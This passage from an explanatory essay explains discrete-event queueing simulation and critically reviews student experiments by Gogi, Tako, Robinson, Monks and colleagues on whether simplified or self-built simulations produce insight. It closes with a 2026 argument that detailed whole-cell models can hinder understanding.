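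The cut-off date also matters, because a count that ends on 1 July leaves out the following winter. Rice and colleagues found that measures which hold back a first wave can leave more people exposed to a second, so some of the 23,000 might have died that winter instead. Others would have lived long enough to get a vaccine, and how many depends on what the government would have done in the autumn.

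## Experiments on users: do people learn from simplified simulations?

Phillips, the lignin modeller and the Imperial epidemiologists all built their own models or had years of training. Researchers can test whether ordinary users learn from a simplified simulation, and a small group has done so with students, mostly using simulations of queues. Stewart Robinson, who studies simulation at Loughborough University, co-wrote most of these studies, so they are not the work of independent laboratories.

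### How a queueing simulation works

Suppose that one operator answers a telephone health line. A call comes in every ten minutes on average and lasts nine minutes on average, but both times vary. The program draws the times at random and keeps a list of coming events, such as a new call or the end of one. Its clock jumps from each event to the next instead of advancing in tiny equal steps, so researchers call this discrete-event simulation. A run might begin like this, with all times in minutes:

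| Caller | Rings at | Length of call | Operator answers at | Call ends at | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 15 | 6 | 21 | 2 |
| 3 | 18 | 5 | 21 | 26 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 9 | 26 | 35 | 6 |
| 5 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 0 |

If a call came exactly every ten minutes and lasted exactly nine, nobody would wait. The averages here are the same, but three of the five callers wait. The operator is idle between minutes 35 and 40, and cannot save that time for a busier moment.

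Over a long run the queue gets much worse. If *s* is the average length of a call and *u* is the share of the time that the operator is busy, then under the usual assumptions about randomness the average caller spends this long waiting and talking:

time = *s* / (1 − *u*)

This operator is busy 90 per cent of the time, so the average is 90 minutes. It would be 18 minutes if the operator were busy half the time, and 180 minutes if busy 95 per cent of the time. Callers to two such operators with separate queues also average 90 minutes, but if the operators share a single queue the average falls to *s* / (1 − *u*²), or about 47 minutes, because neither sits idle while someone waits for the other.

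### Moments of insight on a telephone health line

People who sell or use simulations often say that simulations give clients "insight". Gogi, Tako and Robinson tested this with 67 undergraduates in *An Experimental Investigation into the Role of Simulation Models in Generating Insights* (2016). They defined insight as an "Aha!" moment, which required a student to get stuck, then find the solution and be able to explain why it worked.

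The students had to staff an evening shift on a health line. An operator cost £80 and took 10 minutes per call, a nurse cost £150 and took 6 minutes, and a doctor cost £240 and took 5. The total cost could not exceed £2,200, and callers could spend no more than 12 minutes in the system on average. The solution was to employ no operators, for example by using five doctors. Operators cost the least for the number of calls they can handle, at about £13 a shift for each call an hour, compared with £15 for a nurse and £20 for a doctor. But they often overestimate how urgent a call is or pass it on, and a call that goes from an operator to a nurse takes about 16 minutes even if nobody waits. The researchers had written the problem so that students would assume they needed all three kinds of staff and more people than the solution requires.

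One group used a simulation and watched an animation of the calls, with the total cost and average time shown at the end. A second group used the same simulation but saw only detailed statistics. The third had paper and calculators. Everyone had 30 minutes.

| | Animation | Statistics | No model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 25 | 22 | 20 |
| Solved the problem | 12 (48%) | 13 (59%) | 5 (25%) |
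| Solved it with insight | 7 (28%) | 11 (50%) | 3 (15%) |

(The paper prints 24 per cent for 7 out of 25, which is a slip.)

The 47 model users solved the problem more often than the others, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. For insight, that probability was 5.5 per cent, just over the usual limit of 5. The statistics group did better on insight than the no-model group, with a probability of 2 per cent. However, these tests counted only differences in the expected direction. Counting both directions raises the statistics group's probability to about 4 per cent, above the 2.5 per cent limit that Gogi and colleagues had set for that comparison.

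The definition of insight also excludes people who see the answer at once. Two students without a model solved the problem at their first attempt, but they did not count because they had never been stuck. If they are included, the no-model group scores 25 per cent, about the same as the animation group.

Gogi and colleagues did not assign students to the no-model group at random. These students came from another university, were further on in their degrees and had taken courses in simulation. The researchers therefore expected them to do better, and argue that this makes the model users' success more impressive. That is fair, but the model users could also check every attempt against the targets, while the students with calculators had no reliable way to find out whether a plan worked. Model users typically tried dozens of plans. Seven of the 25 who found the solution could not explain it,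 and some of those seven had probably found it by trial and error.

Some students had false insights, in which they broke out of the usual way of thinking but in the wrong direction. Six students in the animation group and two in the statistics group thought of employing no doctors and never solved the problem. The animation group had almost as many false insights as real ones. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, but the successful students showed a similar pattern. Both groups took about nine minutes to question the assumption that they needed all three kinds of staff. Most of the animation users then tried removing the experts and needed a median of 11 more minutes to reach the solution, compared with about two for the statistics users.

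Earlier experiments had given mixed results on whether animation helps. Gogi and colleagues suggest that watching it encourages quick, intuitive guesses, though they add that animation might work better for a different task. SIMUL8, the firm whose software they used, gave them money and advice. Because it makes animated simulations, the firm is unlikely to have wanted a poor result for animation, but it also has an interest in the broader finding that simulations produce insight.

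Anastasia Gogi judged the written answers herself, three times at intervals of about three weeks, and her judgements agreed 91 per cent of the time. She was therefore consistent, but another judge might not have agreed with her. For her doctoral thesis, *Insight generation in simulation studies* (2016), she also interviewed simulation consultants about clients who had come to see a problem differently. In their accounts, both the consultant and the model played a role, so some of the insights credited to simulations may come from the person explaining the model.

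### A simple model and a fuller one

The health-line experiment compared using a model with using none. Tako, Tsioptsias and Robinson, in *Can We Learn from Simplified Simulation Models?*, asked whether the model's level of detail matters. Their 58 students worked in nine groups on the problems of an ambulance service that sent 30 per cent of its calls to a clinical team for a second assessment. Its managers were considering raising this to 40 or 50 per cent so that fewer patients would go to hospital unnecessarily.

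Three groups used what the researchers called an adequate model, adapted from one that ambulance staff had helped develop and accepted as valid. Three used a simpler version that gave roughly the same results with fewer steps and two kinds of resource instead of three. The last three had no simulation and drew a diagram of the service instead. In questionnaires before and after the task, students wrote whether they agreed with the managers' idea, disagreed or were not sure. The researchers considered 30 per cent the right answer, so they counted any move away from agreement as learning. Only 39 students returned both questionnaires.

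| | No model | Simple model | Adequate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 10 | 16 | 13 |
| Moved away from the managers' idea | 0 | 7 (44%) | 8 (62%) |
| Did not move | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Moved towards it | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Groups that recommended 30 per cent | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The difference between students who used a simulation and those who had none was statistically significant, but it means little. The written case contained no hint that 30 per cent was right, and the researchers did not expect anyone to work it out without a simulation. The result shows only that students who received new information changed their minds more often than students who did not.

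The difference between the two models was not significant, and Tako and colleagues conclude that simple models can lead to similar levels of learning. They add that users of the simple model understood the problem better. This claim seems to be based mainly on the group presentations, in which two simple-model groups and one adequate-model group gave the right answer, a difference of only one group.

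Tsioptsias (2018), in *Can We Learn from Wrong Models?*, tested students individually to avoid the complication of group work. One of two groups of 32 used an adequate model of an ambulance service, and the other used an "oversimplified" one. The two groups' attitudes changed by similar amounts. Users of the oversimplified model thought it less representative of the real service, but found it about as useful for the task. This fits Hodges's view that a bad model can have good uses, but the two-page paper gives no figures for the changes in attitude.

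### When "no difference" is not "the same"

A difference that isn't statistically significant could be due to chance, but that doesn't show that two models teach equally well, especially when few people took part. In the ambulance experiment, the share of users who changed their minds was 18 percentage points higher with the adequate model than with the simple one. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from a difference of about 20 points in favour of the simple model to about 50 in favour of the adequate one. To detect a true difference of 18 points reliably, researchers would need around 120 students for each model, and this experiment had 13 and 16.

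Even this is too generous, because students who spend an hour and a half in the same group influence one another. Each model had only three groups, so in some ways the experiment had three participants per model.

Researchers who want to show that two models teach equally well have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say 10 points, and then collect enough data to show that the true difference is smaller. Tsioptsias's larger groups come closer to meeting this standard, but 32 students per model are still too few to rule out a 10-point difference.

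The other difficulty is that a change of attitude may not be an improvement. In the adequate model, students could meet every target at 30 per cent without much effort. According to Tako and colleagues, they could also have found a solution at 40 or 50 per cent, but it would have taken too long. A student who still favoured 40 per cent was therefore not clearly wrong about the model, let alone about a real ambulance service. A student who moved from "agree" to "not sure" also counted as having learned, even if the model had only confused them.

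The health line with one operator shows how misleading this measure can be. If someone simplified the simulation by removing the random variation, a call would come exactly every ten minutes and last exactly nine. Users would see an operator who is busy 90 per cent of the time and callers who never wait. Many would conclude that keeping staff busy doesn't make callers wait, and a questionnaire would record a large change of attitude. In the version with random variation, callers spend an average of 90 minutes waiting and on the call.

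Tako and colleagues avoided this problem by making a simple model whose results stayed close to those of the fuller one. Their experiment therefore does not help a user who has only the simple model and does not know whether the missing details matter.

### Does helping to build a model teach more?

In Morgan's view, people learn from models by building them as well as by using them. Simulation consultants similarly often say that clients learn much of what they need by helping to build the model. Monks, Robinson and Kotiadis (2014), in *Learning from Discrete-Event Simulation*, tested this claim with 64 business students and a simulated hospital emergency department.

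The researchers assigned the students at random to three groups. The first received a finished model and experimented with it. The second had the same total time but spent most of it helping to build the model, which left only 15 minutes to experiment. The third helped to build the model and then had an hour to experiment. To help build it, a student sat beside a researcher, looked at a very simple model and asked for more detail, such as doctors of different seniority. The researcher then opened a version prepared in advance. Every student ended up with the same model.

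The students were meant to learn that keeping staff busy all the time leads to long waits. Before and after, they rated how likely various results of busy staff were and how good or bad each would be. Overall, attitudes changed by about the same amount in all three groups.

Later papers, including those on the health line and the ambulance service, summarize this experiment as showing that people who used a finished model learned more than people who helped to build one. The evidence for that is weak. The difference appears on only one of the two attitude measures, only after leaving out every student whose attitude had not moved in the right direction, and only under a lenient test that allows a 10 per cent risk of a false alarm. Leaving out those students makes a method that teaches some people well and misleads others look better than it is. On that same measure, 81 per cent of the builders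 with little time moved in the right direction, compared with 70 per cent of those who used the finished model.

The difference between builders and users was clearer in what the students chose to investigate. Of the 20 builders with plenty of time whose results the researchers analysed, 19 tested something that was not on the list they had received. Only 9 of the 20 users of the finished model did so. In an early version of the model, patients were treated in order of arrival, and those with serious injuries spent longer in the department than those with minor ones. Once serious cases had priority, this reversed. The change surprised several builders, and five of them later removed the priority rule to see what it did. None of the users of the finished model tried this, perhaps because they had never seen the department without the rule.

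A follow-up paper, *Can involving clients in simulation studies help them solve their future problems?* (Monks, Robinson and Kotiadis, 2015), reported how the same students did on eight new queueing problems, set in hospitals, call centres and a food factory. Students got a problem right only if they chose the right answer and gave a correct reason.

| | Used a finished model | Helped to build, little time to experiment | Helped to build, plenty of time |
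|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 1¼ hours | 1¼ hours | 2 hours |
| Problems solved, out of 8 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Errors made with high confidence | 37% | 56% | 49% |

The builders with plenty of time solved about one more problem than the others. They also had 45 more minutes, and no group spent two hours using a finished model, so we cannot tell whether the building or the extra time helped. When the total time was the same, people who built a model and people who used a finished one scored almost the same. This is consistent with Morgan's view that people learn in both ways, but it does not support the consultants' view that building is better. If a client has only an hour or so, building a model leaves less time to experiment with it.

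Every group used a simulation before trying the eight problems, so the scores also do not show how much any of the students had learned.

### Confident and wrong

The follow-up comes closest to measuring false insight. After each problem, the students rated their confidence from 1 to 9 and were told that anything above 5 meant they believed they were right. Their median rating was 7. They overestimated the share of problems they had solved by an average of 47 percentage points.

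One student had just spent over an hour with a simulation of queues. To shorten the wait for a police call centre, she wanted to split it into smaller regional centres so that the staff could specialize, and she rated her confidence at 8. But for the two operators in the earlier example, splitting one queue into two raises the average time from 47 minutes to 90.

Both groups of builders were highly confident in a larger share of their errors than the users of the finished model were. The evidence for this is good for the builders with little time and weaker for those with plenty. The researchers probably counted errors differently for their two measures, since people who overestimate themselves by 47 points must be confident in most of their mistakes. Monks and colleagues suggest that people who help build a model feel proud of it and overrate what they know. They also suggest that people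 distrust a model someone else made and so stay more modest. If either explanation is right, the modeller's "feeling for the model", which helped in the lignin case, can also mislead.

Besides confidence, embarrassment seemed to be an obstacle. In the 2014 experiment, one student suggested moving staff around and found that it made the department perform worse. She seemed embarrassed, dismissed the result and from then on tried only obvious improvements such as adding staff. She had plenty of time and had helped to build the model, but she ended up further from the right lesson than when she started.

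All the participants in these experiments were students, while the simulations are meant for managers. In *Model Reuse versus Model Development* (2009), Monks and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bakken and others, in which managers and students played one business simulation and then another with the same underlying structure. In the first game, the students tried many strategies, while the managers did what they did at work. The students then beat the managers in the second game. Gogi and colleagues and Tako and colleagues both cite this experiment to defend their use of students, but it is also a reason to expect managers to learn less from these simulations than the students did.

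Experience with real clients is harder to measure. In *Are "wrong" models useful?*, Tsioptsias, Tako and Robinson (2023) interviewed 22 modellers and collected 54 stories about models that the modeller, the client or both had judged wrong. These stories can show how people cope with a wrong model, but they would not include a client who confidently learned something false from a model that everyone trusted.

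### When more detail gets in the way

The two ambulance experiments tested whether people learn less from a simple model than from a detailed one. Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Simulating is not always understanding* that detail can itself prevent understanding. They have in mind simulations of whole bacterial cells, which track individual kinds of molecule through a complete cycle of growth and division and contain thousands of uncertain numbers.

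Gelens and colleagues do not object to large simulations. Some simulations of the cell's internal skeleton contain hundreds of thousands of filaments but follow only a few rules, whose numbers researchers can often measure separately. The problem arises when a model has more adjustable numbers than the data can determine. If a result depends only on the product of two numbers, and that product has to be 12, researchers cannot tell from the data whether the numbers are 3 and 4 or 2 and 6. The model can then match an experiment without showing which mechanism is at work, as with the practice model of poplar, which has 27 unknown constants.

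The main example is cell division in frog embryos. The cell steadily makes a protein called cyclin B. When enough has built up, a chemical switch flips, and the cell starts to divide and to destroy the protein. When little is left, the switch flips back and the cycle begins again. One model describes the chemistry of the switch, with five changing quantities and 13 adjustable numbers. A smaller model replaces that chemistry with a curve measured in experiments, which leaves two changing quantities and three adjustable numbers.

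Both models produce nearly the same cycle. Gelens and colleagues then asked which rates of making and destroying cyclin B would give a cycle of about 40 minutes. In the detailed model a wide range of rates worked, because changes elsewhere in the chemistry could make up for them. In the smaller model the range was much narrower. The smaller model also makes it easier to see that a switch, together with steady production and destruction, is enough to keep the cycle going, but the detailed model is needed to explain where the switch comes from.

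They therefore recommend building both and comparing them. They advise modellers to remove parts of a large simulation to see what its behaviour depends on, and to find out which numbers control it. Their claim is that researchers have not yet analysed whole-cell models thoroughly enough, not that such models can never bring understanding. They also accept that a detailed model can predict well even if nobody understands why it works.

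Gelens and colleagues warn that a realistic simulation that runs smoothly can give people a sense of understanding without actual understanding. The students who watched the animated health line and then tried to remove the doctors may be an example, although their model was fairly simple. But the 2026 paper contains no experiment on users, so it does not show that whole-cell models give biologists false confidence. To test that, researchers could give one group of biologists the detailed model of the frog embryo and another group the smaller one, and ask both to predict the effect of slowing cyclin B production. They could then compare the predictions, and the biologists' confidence in them, with what happens in real embryos.
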